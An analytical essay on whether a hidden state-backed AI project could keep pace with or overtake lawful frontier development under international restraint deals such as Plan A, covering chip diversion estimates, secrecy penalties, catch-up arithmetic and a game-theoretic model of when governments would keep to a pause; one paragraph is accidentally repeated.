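# Could a Covert AI Project Keep Pace if Open Frontier Development Were Also Restrained?

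## What is being compared, and how relative speed is reckoned

A restraint deal is an agreement between states to slow, cap or halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. None is in force, but there are many drafts, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight of them. The usual motive is fear that companies and governments racing each other will build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking) before anyone knows how to control it.

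The drafts differ in how strict they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban large new training runs and research that leads toward superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same group, describes a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems. Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is looser. It is a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026) in which companies keep building at a pace that governments agree on.

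All of these raise the worry that someone will cheat. A covert project is a hidden, usually state-backed effort to continue the work the deal forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists several versions, starting with a programme run by a state that is very good at security, may own secret data centres, and may have given inspectors no hint that the programme exists.

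The argument about such projects has moved in three steps, starting with the claim that a deal nobody can verify is worthless because whoever cheats will win. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, makes this case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He holds that any agreement limiting China's AI would be "impossible to verify" and that China would be unlikely to abide by it. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, even the character who supports a pause grants that China might sign and then secretly defect. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that sceptics think only futuristic technology could make a deal cheat-proof, a view it disputes.

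The reply is that hiding slows a project down. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, write that a covert project on smuggled chips "couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley nonprofit where Scher and Barnett work, expects some chips and research to escape any deal, but is optimistic that too little would leak to sustain a serious attempt at superintelligence.

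An objection to this reply is that it compares a hidden project with open development at full speed, which a restraint deal would end. Honest developers would have to slow down too, so a cheater would need to beat only the restrained frontier, meaning the most capable AI that declared developers may build under the deal. A project too slow to keep up with unrestrained development could still overtake developers who had stopped. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. It thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain one under a total shutdown.

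### What moves a project forward

Scher names three main inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting on models. It is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100e draws around 10 megawatts.

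Training sets a model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights gets a finished product. Copying the training method instead gives the thief the means to make the next model.

Algorithmic progress covers improvements in methods and in data. With better methods, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. This input matters most over time for a covert project, because a state that can't get any more chips can still find better ways to use the ones it has. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as hardware because better methods can produce more capable models even when the size of training runs is capped.

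An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs once AI systems do most AI research, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Scher and colleagues think this could lead to AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

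### What hiding costs

The secrecy penalty is the factor by which hiding slows a project. If a hidden project makes a tenth as much progress in a year as open developers do, the penalty is ten. The penalty has several parts, and slowing open development affects them differently.

Chips are the part that people have tried hardest to count. A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a guess of 10,000 to 500,000 H100e for the chips that would escape monitoring under a strict deal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If one such chip counts as roughly one H100, the hidden stock is about 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the total. That stock should shrink over time, since chips burn out and the deal would track new ones from the factory onward.

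In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's study of AI pauses, research speed grows with the square root of the compute spent on research. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace, and a project with a hundredth of the compute still moves at a tenth of the speed. Applied to the range above, this rule gives a covert project roughly 2 to 16 percent of normal speed on chips alone. This figure is crude, because Gan assumed the rule and did not estimate it, and because the range compares the project with the world's whole stock of chips, which no single open developer has. Compared with one company's research fleet, the covert project's relative speed would be higher.

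Staff are scarce too. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier research in the thousands or tens of thousands. The post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a gut estimate that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its present rate if the top 500 stopped work. A covert project could recruit only some of these people, colleagues would notice when well-known researchers vanished, and every recruit could inform on the project. This part of the penalty may not last, though. Once AI does the research, a project can make as many copies of it as its chips can run, so the shortage of staff becomes mostly a shortage of chips. Such copies are also much harder to detect than people.

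The delay caused by compartmentalisation is harder to quantify. Secret programmes divide their work so that each team knows only what it needs to. This limits what one defector can reveal, but it also means that a team can spend months on a problem another team has already solved. Security checks on each new person take months, and some good researchers fail them. The programme must also change its buildings and networks before work can begin.

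The last factor is the loss of outside exchange. A hidden project can't publish, debate its work at conferences or offer its best model to customers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that secretive developers will care less about selling their most advanced models to millions of people. Without those sales, they lose revenue and the steady supply of complaints that open companies learn from. But the hidden team can still read whatever others publish openly.

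If the rest of the world slows down, the covert project still has few chips, a small staff and compartmentalized work, because these limits come from hiding. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, one commenter points out that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not, which is why Plan A lets the open side grow mainly by adding compute. If open researchers discover less, the covert project has less to copy, so restraint slows it as well. How much it slows depends on how heavily it relied on outside research.

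There may also be an effect in the opposite direction. A reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post objected that a ban would leave chips and researchers idle, and that a drug cartel, for example, could acquire both. The institute answered that existing chips would stay in lawful use under monitoring, and that social pressure and government action would keep all but a few researchers from defecting. The answer about chips seems stronger than the one about researchers, at least when the recruiter is a researcher's own government.

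### The arithmetic

To compare the two sides, take as normal speed the pace at which the open frontier would have advanced with no deal, and measure progress in years at that pace. If both sides move at constant speeds, then:

gap after T years = initial gap + (open speed − covert speed) × T

Suppose a covert project starts one year behind and moves at a tenth of normal speed, so in ten years it makes one year's worth of progress. If open development is unrestrained, the gap after ten years is 1 + (1 − 0.1) × 10, or ten years. If the deal has slowed open development to a fifth of normal speed, the gap is 1 + (0.2 − 0.1) × 10, or two years. The gap is half a year if open development runs at a twentieth of normal speed, and zero if it has halted.

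| Open frontier moves at | Gap after ten years | If the open side then halted, it would stay ahead for |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10 years | 100 years |
| A fifth of normal speed | 2 years | 20 years |
| A twentieth of normal speed | Half a year | 5 years |
| Zero (halted) | None | No time at all |

The covert project does the same work in every row of the table, and the rejoinder depends only on the change in the open side's speed. It fails if the open side is even slightly faster, because the gap then keeps growing and the covert project never catches up. If the open side is slower, the covert project catches up after a time equal to the initial gap divided by the difference in speeds. That is ten years against a halted frontier and twenty against one moving at a twentieth of normal speed.

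"Years behind" is ambiguous, and Gan separates three measures. The capability gap is the distance between the two sides. The calendar lag is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Catch-up time, shown in the last column of the table, is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. These can differ widely. In the invented example, the covert project takes ten years to reach the point where the open frontier stood when the deal began. Its calendar lag is therefore ten years in each of the first three rows, but the distance it has left to cover ranges from ten years of normal progress down to six months.

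Constant speeds are a simplification, and two things could make them change. One is the covert project's copying of open research. Suppose that in the example 60 percent of the project's speed came from copied methods, and that a halt cut off the supply completely. Its own research would then advance at 4 percent of normal speed, and closing a one-year gap would take 25 years instead of ten. In practice the supply would decline gradually, as it does in Gan's model of a follower that uses the leader's discoveries.

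The other is acceleration. During an intelligence explosion, a year of normal progress brings increasingly large gains in capability. In Gan's illustrative scenario, open developers at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and half of the gain arrives in the last three months. A project six months behind near the end of that period therefore has a much larger capability gap to close than one six months behind at the start. The date of the deal matters for the same reason. The follow-up discussion to *Additional research for Plan A* calls covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins deep into the explosion, when a cheater could take highly capable AI researchers into hiding.

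### The four unknowns

In real cases, the outcome depends on the four quantities in the formula (covert speed, restrained speed, starting gap and time available), none of which is well known.

The rough range for covert speed was 2 to 16 percent of normal, based on chips alone, before subtracting for staffing and compartmentalization or adding for copying. Restrained speed is partly a matter of choice, since the signatories decide what to allow. Under a Halt, the lawful frontier does not advance. Scher informally guesses that a ban on research would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative, and it measures effort rather than speed. Still, the guesses for the two sides overlap, which leaves unclear which speed is larger, and the whole result depends on that.

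Estimates of the starting gap vary less. McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States, and Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. At the hypothetical tenth of normal speed, a covert project would need six years and eight months to close an eight-month gap with a halted frontier, and five years to close a six-month gap. These figures apply only if the side that is behind cheats. If the leading state cheats, it has no gap to close and is ahead of a halted frontier from the first day.

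The remaining factor is time, which runs until the deal ends or someone finds and stops the project. The pause lasts 36 months in Gan's worked example and five years in Plan A, but Barnett and Scher think the research needed to end a Halt safely could take decades. If the frontier is halted and a covert project moves at a tenth of normal speed, it gains less than four months' worth of normal progress in 36 months, half a year's worth in five years, and three years' worth in thirty years. The thirty-year gain is more than four times the lead that McGuire attributes to the United States.

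## The view that a covert project would still fall far behind

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has made the most detailed case that a cheater would stay behind, in a scenario called Plan A. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A, which Axios covered on 9 July 2026, describes what governments should do instead. The group calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

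Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, who wrote Plan A, are not confident that anyone will adopt it. The summary of his 80,000 Hours discussion, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. The argument about cheating assumes that the plan has been signed.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the plan, explains how it would work. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing chips, and move them into data centres that auditors from both countries can inspect. Companies keep training stronger models, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise in step. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at what the team calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human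 experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work for some years on making superintelligence safe before anyone builds it.

Developers have to publish their training methods, though they keep their weights secret. A covert project can therefore read much of what lawful developers learn, but it doesn't get access to their chips.

The argument that a covert project would fall far behind rests mainly on its having fewer chips. When a reader asked why such a project would be so slow, an author at the AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project "will have much much less compute than a typical project".

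### How many chips a cheater could keep

The covert-project supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. That figure is the median, with an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. One co-author thinks an American covert project could probably hide about as much.

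Other figures seem to conflict with that one. The team has also given the median as 1.5 million H100e, the covert project has about 500,000 in the branch of the story where China cheats, and Alexander mentions 1.5 percent of chips.

The 1.5 million appears to be the 0.5 percent expressed in chips, which implies a world total of 300 million H100e when the deal begins. That is compatible with the story, which has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and the total still climbing fast. An author at the AI Futures Project adds that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". A cheater could divert that many chips, but inspectors might later find some of them, or the project might stay small to avoid notice. That probably explains why the branch gives the covert project only a third as many.

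Alexander's figure is harder to interpret. It could be the top of the interval, rounded, which is the most that might escape if the search goes badly. But Alexander also writes that America could be sure of at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, and 1.5 percent of China's chips is far fewer than 1.5 percent of the world's.

But Alexander also writes that America could be sure of at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, and 1.5 percent of China's chips is far fewer than 1.5 percent of the world's.

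Past chip smuggling provides a check on this view. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China, in violation of American export rules, by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, a third of China's, and roughly as much as xAI, a leading American lab, had at the time.

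Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first, about 530,000, adds up cases from indictments and press reports and corrects for undetected ones. The second, about 700,000, is based on sales in the Chinese resale market. The reported cases total nearly 300,000, so the correction accounts for much of the first estimate, and it is close to a guess. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the diverted compute was detected, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

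At face value, this suggests the Plan A estimate is too low. Three percent is six times the team's median and twice the top of its interval. Even the low end of the smuggling range is about 1.3 percent of the world's compute. In absolute terms, smugglers had moved more compute by 2025 than the covert project has in the story.

But chips smuggled into China are not necessarily hidden there. Selling them is legal inside the country, and journalists could find the vendors and ask about volumes. Nobody had to hide the chips from inspectors like those Plan A would require, who would work in the country with the government's formal consent. The smuggling figure therefore overstates how many of these chips would stay hidden once a search began. The total number of hidden chips could still exceed that figure, since a government could also hold back chips it bought legally or made at home.

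The world's stock of chips is also growing. By 2029, the old 660,000 H100e would be a third of one percent of a world stock of 200 million, a share below the team's median. The number of chips smugglers add before then matters more. Epoch AI estimates that they added 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, a threefold rise in a year. If smuggled chips kept their 3 percent share of the world total, they would reach six million H100e by 2029. They may not, because export rules have loosened on paper and the authorities have broken up several large smuggling operations.

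If 660,000 H100e was 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's, then China held about 9 percent of the world's compute. At the team's percentages, China would have to hide about one in eighteen of its chips to divert 0.5 percent of the world's compute, or about one in six to divert 1.4 percent. If Alexander's 1.5 percent is read as a share of China's chips, it would be only 0.14 percent of the world's, near the bottom of the team's interval. China's share may be different by 2029.

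### From chips to speed

In the branch, the covert project has 500,000 H100e, or 1/400 of the world's compute. About half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so the project has about 1/200 as much as all AI research combined. No single lab has all of that, so the leading labs just before the deal are a better comparison. The team estimates that the covert project has about 30 times less compute than a leading lab had then. If that ratio applies to the 500,000 figure, a leading lab had about 15 million H100e.

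The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having a tenth of the research compute would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The team calls this modelling central to any estimate of what compute controls can achieve.

A tenfold cut in chips presumably slows research less than tenfold because a project short of chips drops its least promising experiments first. The slowdown is still large, probably because in an intelligence explosion the chips run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller slowdown, by a factor of 3.2, which is just outside the team's interval.

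The team states its rule only for a factor of ten. To extend it to 30, suppose that it is a power law, so that every further tenfold cut multiplies the delay by six again. Then:

slowdown = (compute ratio)^0.78

The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 6. A project with one-thirtieth of the compute would be about 14 times slower, or about 6 and 22 times slower at the two ends of the team's interval.

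This extrapolation comes close to the dates in the AI Futures Project's scenario. One reader worked out that the scenario's deal takes full effect in early 2030, that an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, and that the covert project reaches TED-AI only in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was baffled that one year of work should take more than ten, but at a fourteenth of the speed it would take fourteen. The match is partly luck, because the extrapolation leaves out copied methods, which would speed the project up, and the shortage of staff, which would slow it down.

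The date is also sensitive to the assumptions behind it. With the hidden stock held at 500,000 H100e, the team's interval for the speed rule alone gives dates from 2036 to 2052. The covert project would finish before 2040 if a tenfold cut in compute slowed research by less than about 4.8 times, which is well within that interval. The date is similarly sensitive to how much work is left when the deal begins, because at this speed the covert project needs fourteen months to make one month of racing progress. A deal that came half a year earlier would set it back by seven years.

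The size of the hidden stock matters most. The table below shows the year an undisturbed covert project would finish one year's worth of racing progress, using the rule's central value and assuming the leading lab has 15 million H100e.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Less compute than a leading lab | Slowdown | Finishes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 75 times | 29 times | 2059 |
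| 500,000 | 0.25% | 30 times | 14 times | 2044 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 10 times | 6 times | 2036 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 5.4 times | 3.7 times | 2033 |
| 6 million | 3% | 2.5 times | 2 times | 2032 |

With 1.5 million H100e, the team's median for a covert project before detection, a project that was never found would reach superintelligence four years before the lawful side. The argument from compute therefore also depends on a good chance that inspectors would find a large project, or that fear of inspectors would keep the project small. The deal looks better if the thirtyfold ratio applies to the 1.5 million figure rather than the 500,000 figure. A leading lab would then have had 45 million H100e, and every date in the table would be later.

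The deal also slows the lawful frontier that the covert project has to keep up with. On the reader's dates, Plan A spreads the last year of progress at racing speed over ten years, so the lawful side averages a tenth of racing speed while the covert project averages a fourteenth. If the two start level, the covert project will have done about 70 percent of the remaining work by 2040, leaving it only three and a half months of racing progress behind.

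The gap looks wider by other measures. The covert project reaches superintelligence four years after the lawful side does, and TED-AI about eight years after. If progress accelerates as it does in Gan's scenario, those last few months of racing progress also account for a large part of the total gain in capability. The covert project is therefore far behind in time and probably in capability, but the difference in speed is small enough that a modest error in either estimate could reverse it.

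The model's result also depends on some safeguards around lawful AIs. From the mid-2030s, lawful TED-AIs could do a covert project's research far better than its own models could. The team expects the project to find it very hard to use them unnoticed, because Plan A monitors how people use deployed models. If the monitoring failed, the project would gain expert researchers running on other people's chips, and a count of its own chips would understate its strength. Theft of the weights would be worse. The AI Futures Project says the plan depends somewhat on developers eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent such theft, and that they could stay paused until they agreed.

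A commenter on the same post doubted that the shortage of chips is a real obstacle. The commenter estimated that a human brain needs about one petaFLOP per second (a million billion calculations), so 1.5 million H100e could run at least 1.5 million brains' worth of computation. The hidden stock would be ample for a design that used chips as efficiently as the brain uses neurons. The team answers this kind of worry by arguing that sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. It also sees no reason why Plan A would make such a discovery more likely. This argument relies on base rates, so it can suggest that the risk is small but can't rule it out.

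### Chips that wear out

All the dates in the table assume that the hidden GPUs keep working, and a covert project would struggle to replace those that fail. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario believed that GPUs mostly break after about five years of use, but gave no source for that figure. The commenter also did not remember the team's covert-project supplement dealing with this.

If the figure is even roughly right, it changes the result a lot. Suppose that chips fail at a steady rate and last five years on average, so that about 18 percent of the surviving stock fails each year. A project that starts with 500,000 H100e runs at a fourteenth of racing speed at first, then slows down as its stock shrinks. However long it runs, it completes less than half a year of racing progress and never reaches superintelligence. With an average chip life of ten years, it completes about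 nine-tenths of the year it needs. It reaches superintelligence only if chips last much longer, in about 2050 if their average life is twenty years.

Chip ageing delays a project much less if it starts with a large stock. With a five-year chip lifetime, a project that starts with 1.5 million H100e finishes in about 2047 instead of 2036, while one that starts with 2.8 million finishes in 2035, only about two years later than it would without ageing. About two-thirds of the larger project's chips have failed by then, but it does most of its work while more than half are still running.

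These calculations leave out better methods, which would let each surviving chip do more. Running chips gently may also make them last longer, though the project would get less work out of them. On balance, ageing supports the team's conclusion about small projects. It also reduces the threat from chips smuggled before 2026, since most of those would be around five years old when Plan A takes full effect.

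### The odds

The team's best-guess modelling gives a covert project of this kind about a 10 percent chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. All things considered, one co-author estimates about a 20 percent chance that a covert project overtakes development under the deal or gets close enough to force the signatories to act.

The two figures differ partly because they count different things. The 10 percent comes from a model and covers only projects that stay hidden. The 20 percent is a personal judgement, which can allow for the model being wrong, and it also covers a project that pushes the signatories to abandon their caution before it overtakes them. However, the 10 percent seems to assume that a covert project exists, while the 20 percent is a risk for Plan A as a whole, including the possibility that nobody cheats. The same co-author thinks either side may be unlikely to try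 a covert project, so on that basis the 20 percent figure should be the lower of the two. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and the disagreement remains.

Both figures also come from a scenario in which the American government makes good decisions. The diversion estimate assumes competent enforcement, and the table shows how much earlier the covert project's date would be if poor enforcement allowed more chips to be diverted.

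The team worries more that the deal will openly break down than that a covert project will succeed. It estimates about a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades within its first ten years. The co-author who gives covert projects a 20 percent chance considers a covert success somewhat worse than a breakdown, but not by enough to offset its lower likelihood.

None of the authors claims that a covert project would stay behind forever. Alexander writes that it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to go through an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. He gives this as one reason for Plan A to finish its work within a decade or so. The team also expects that by 2040 new technology will make it possible to confidently rule out hidden projects. If that technology failed to appear and the signatories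 held the lawful frontier at TED-AI until 2050, the covert project in the story would have had six years to spare.

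## The view that restraint would let a covert project catch up and pass

If lawful frontier development stops, even a slow covert project will eventually catch up. At a fourteenth of racing speed, the covert project in the Plan A story would close an eight-month gap in a little over nine years, and any further progress would put it ahead. A shortage of chips and staff can delay this, but only stopping the project can prevent it.

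This calculation assumes constant speeds, but a follower that copies the leader doesn't have one. Gan models the copying and then works out under what conditions two governments would keep to a pause that either could break in secret.

### Copying and catching up

Gan's model has two players, a leader and a follower. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, which is TED-AI. The leader's progress depends on its research compute and on how much its current models help with the research:

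leader's speed = research productivity × √(research compute)

Gan makes productivity ten times higher at the top of the scale than at the bottom, so progress accelerates. The follower has a second source of progress:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research obeys the same rule as the leader's, at a lower level. The second term is diffusion, the transfer of methods, data or models from the leader to the follower. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and has a lot to copy, and it falls to zero when the two are level.

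Now suppose the leader halts. If the follower's own research runs at a constant rate, the follower draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of copied progress to own research at the moment of the halt. Take a follower that has kept pace six months behind the leader and gets 80 percent of its progress from copying. At its old speed it would cover the distance in six months, but in fact it needs twelve. It closes the first half of the gap in under four months and takes more than eight over the second half, because by then there is less left to copy.

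The twelve months is an input to the model. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The team expects it to take that long because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Gan assumes a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, then solves for the amount of copying, or diffusion, that would make both true. In the full model, where compute and productivity grow, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

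The 81 percent figure therefore follows from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, and it changes a lot if they change. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months and speeds are constant, a four-month lead implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent. Nobody has measured the share directly.

The team used its estimate to argue that the United States could safely slow down alone for a while, which would be about a year on that estimate.

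### Why the response time shrinks

In Gan's version of a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, which they use to serve customers and study safety. Compute doubles every six months, so under the square-root rule each country's potential research speed doubles every year.

A follower that cheats later starts from the same capability as one that cheats immediately, but does research faster. If it cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After a year of compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The gap inspectors can see between the two countries stays the same throughout.

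As a result, detection that was fast enough at first becomes too slow. Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover cheating. If the follower starts cheating on day one, the leader still has two months to spare when inspectors find out, but if it starts in month 12, the follower has already been ahead for more than a month by then.

According to Gan, the leader restarts in time if detection and the restart together take less time than the follower needs to catch up, unless the pause was due to end sooner anyway. After restarting, the leader must also progress at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, or the follower will overtake it later.

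### When two governments would keep to a pause

A leader that could respond in time might choose not to, and a follower might think the gamble worth taking. Gan handles these choices with a game in which each country either pauses or advances. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future another 4, which they split evenly unless one of them gets away with a secret advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These numbers produce the following payoffs:

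| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan starts by assuming that two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both show restraint than if they race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so they race.

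Monitoring makes cheating less attractive if a caught cheater faces a renewed race, worth 1.0 to it, instead of the 3.2 it hoped for. This requires the victim to restart development, which it would do in the table because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. More generally, restarting is worthwhile when the share of control the victim recovers, weighted by the chance of survival, exceeds the extra development cost plus the extra danger of the race.

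The agreement then has to pass a test with two sides. Inspectors must catch cheats often enough that cheating doesn't pay, and the monitoring must cost each country no more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. If m is the average number of findings per month when someone is cheating, and w is the number of months in which a finding would still be useful, then:

0.383 / w ≤ m ≤ 1.5 / 27

The 0.383 is the logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5 and measures how tempting a secret advance is compared with cooperation. The 27 is the assumed cost of one unit of monitoring. Both sides of the test hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. With no delay in restarting, w is the follower's catch-up time, which falls as the pause goes on.

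| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for enough inspectors. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9, the deadline that Gan's title refers to.

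At the start of the pause, monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating catches only 32 percent of cheats in time. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would fail to catch about half in time. Cutting the failure rate to one in ten would take about three and a half times that much monitoring. A government that cares mainly about never being overtaken, rather than average payoffs, would have good reason to refuse this deal from the first day.

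The month-18.9 deadline depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the monitoring cost is invented too. Halving that cost keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the leader could expect 60 percent of control after a race instead of half, the follower would have less to lose by cheating, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9. If both sides promise to do the same safety research, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable, which extends the deadline to month 25.5.

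Gan also replaces the game's mild risks with those in the AI Futures Project's worked example, where full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume racing, so its threat to race isn't credible until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough. The agreement works only from then until month 10.4. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less, and the agreement lasts about three days.

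The catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, regardless of these payoffs, and the problem is worse between rivals with similar resources. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement in Gan's main example. If the two countries have equal capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, and no amount of monitoring deters it if any lead is decisive.

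### Catching up and pulling ahead

The same equations pose a serious problem for the view that a covert project would win. Diffusion brings the follower up to the frontier but no further, because the halted leader produces nothing new to copy. After that, the follower advances only through its own research, which in Gan's calibration runs at 13 percent of the pace the leader could manage at the same capability and date.

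According to Gan, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the frozen frontier after a year and stays ahead for two years. The leader then restarts with 64 times its original compute and reaches TED-AI in under four months, at month 39.6. By the same equations, the follower would reach it around month 48. The follower would get there first only if the pause lasted almost four years.

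So the follower overtakes the leader but still loses the race to TED-AI, unless it can do something decisive with its temporary lead. Gan acknowledges that the game counts being overtaken as the loss, and that the follower's cheating would not be decisive in this calibration if the game were instead decided by who reached TED-AI first.

Gan's follower is also stronger than a covert project would be. It secretly runs its whole national research programme, and its compute doubles every six months. Under a deal that tracked new chips from the factory, a hidden project would have at most a fixed stock. The next table uses fixed stocks in Gan's equations, changes nothing else, and assumes that no chips wear out.

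| Secret programme | Time to reach the halted frontier | Further time to reach TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's follower, with compute doubling every six months | 12 months | 3 years |
| The same follower with a fixed stock of chips | 15 months | 20 years |
| A follower with a tenth of those chips, also fixed | 24 months | 64 years |

Taking away nine-tenths of the chips delays catching up by nine months and TED-AI by more than forty years. The delay in catching up is short because catching up is mostly copying, which needs no compute in Gan's equation. In practice, a covert project would need chips to train its own version of whatever it copied, so the real catch-up times in the middle column are probably longer. Even after a large correction, though, the loss of chips would still delay catching up far less than it delays TED-AI.

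With a fixed stock of chips, there is also no deadline. The cheater needs 15 months whether it starts in the first month or the thirtieth, because waiting no longer speeds up its research. Gan's warning about a shrinking window therefore applies much more to states that can quietly divert part of a growing supply of lawful chips than to a cheater with a warehouse of smuggled ones.

A halt that lasts a generation could still give a covert project enough time to reach TED-AI. The project in the second row would do so about 21 years after it began to cheat, well within the decades that Barnett and Scher think a Halt might have to last.

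A small amount of lawful progress changes the outcome, however. A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Because of the square-root rule, this takes very little compute. In Gan's calibration, the leader needs to devote only 0.86 percent of its compute to research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The argument that a cheater need only beat a restrained frontier therefore holds if the frontier stops completely, but fails if it moves at about an eighth of its normal pace. But near the 0.86 percent threshold, the gap shrinks almost to nothing, and the leader would have no time to respond if anything went wrong. With 5 percent of its compute on research, the leader would always be at least four and a half months ahead.

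### Whether anyone would want to cheat

Gan assumes that each country would most like to advance while the other pauses. The case for this assumption is that a country slightly above any agreed cap has an edge over everyone who respects it. Governments that are more afraid of AI will agree on a lower cap, but on this argument their fear does little to make them keep to it, because exceeding a lower cap still gives a country an edge.

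The reply is that leaders who truly believe the next generation of AI could kill everyone won't want to build it, even in secret. Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how high they would have to think the risk is. Under those payoffs, a country does better by cheating than by cooperating because advancing alone carries only a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If its leaders put that chance above 34 percent, they would do better to comply, even if nobody were watching.

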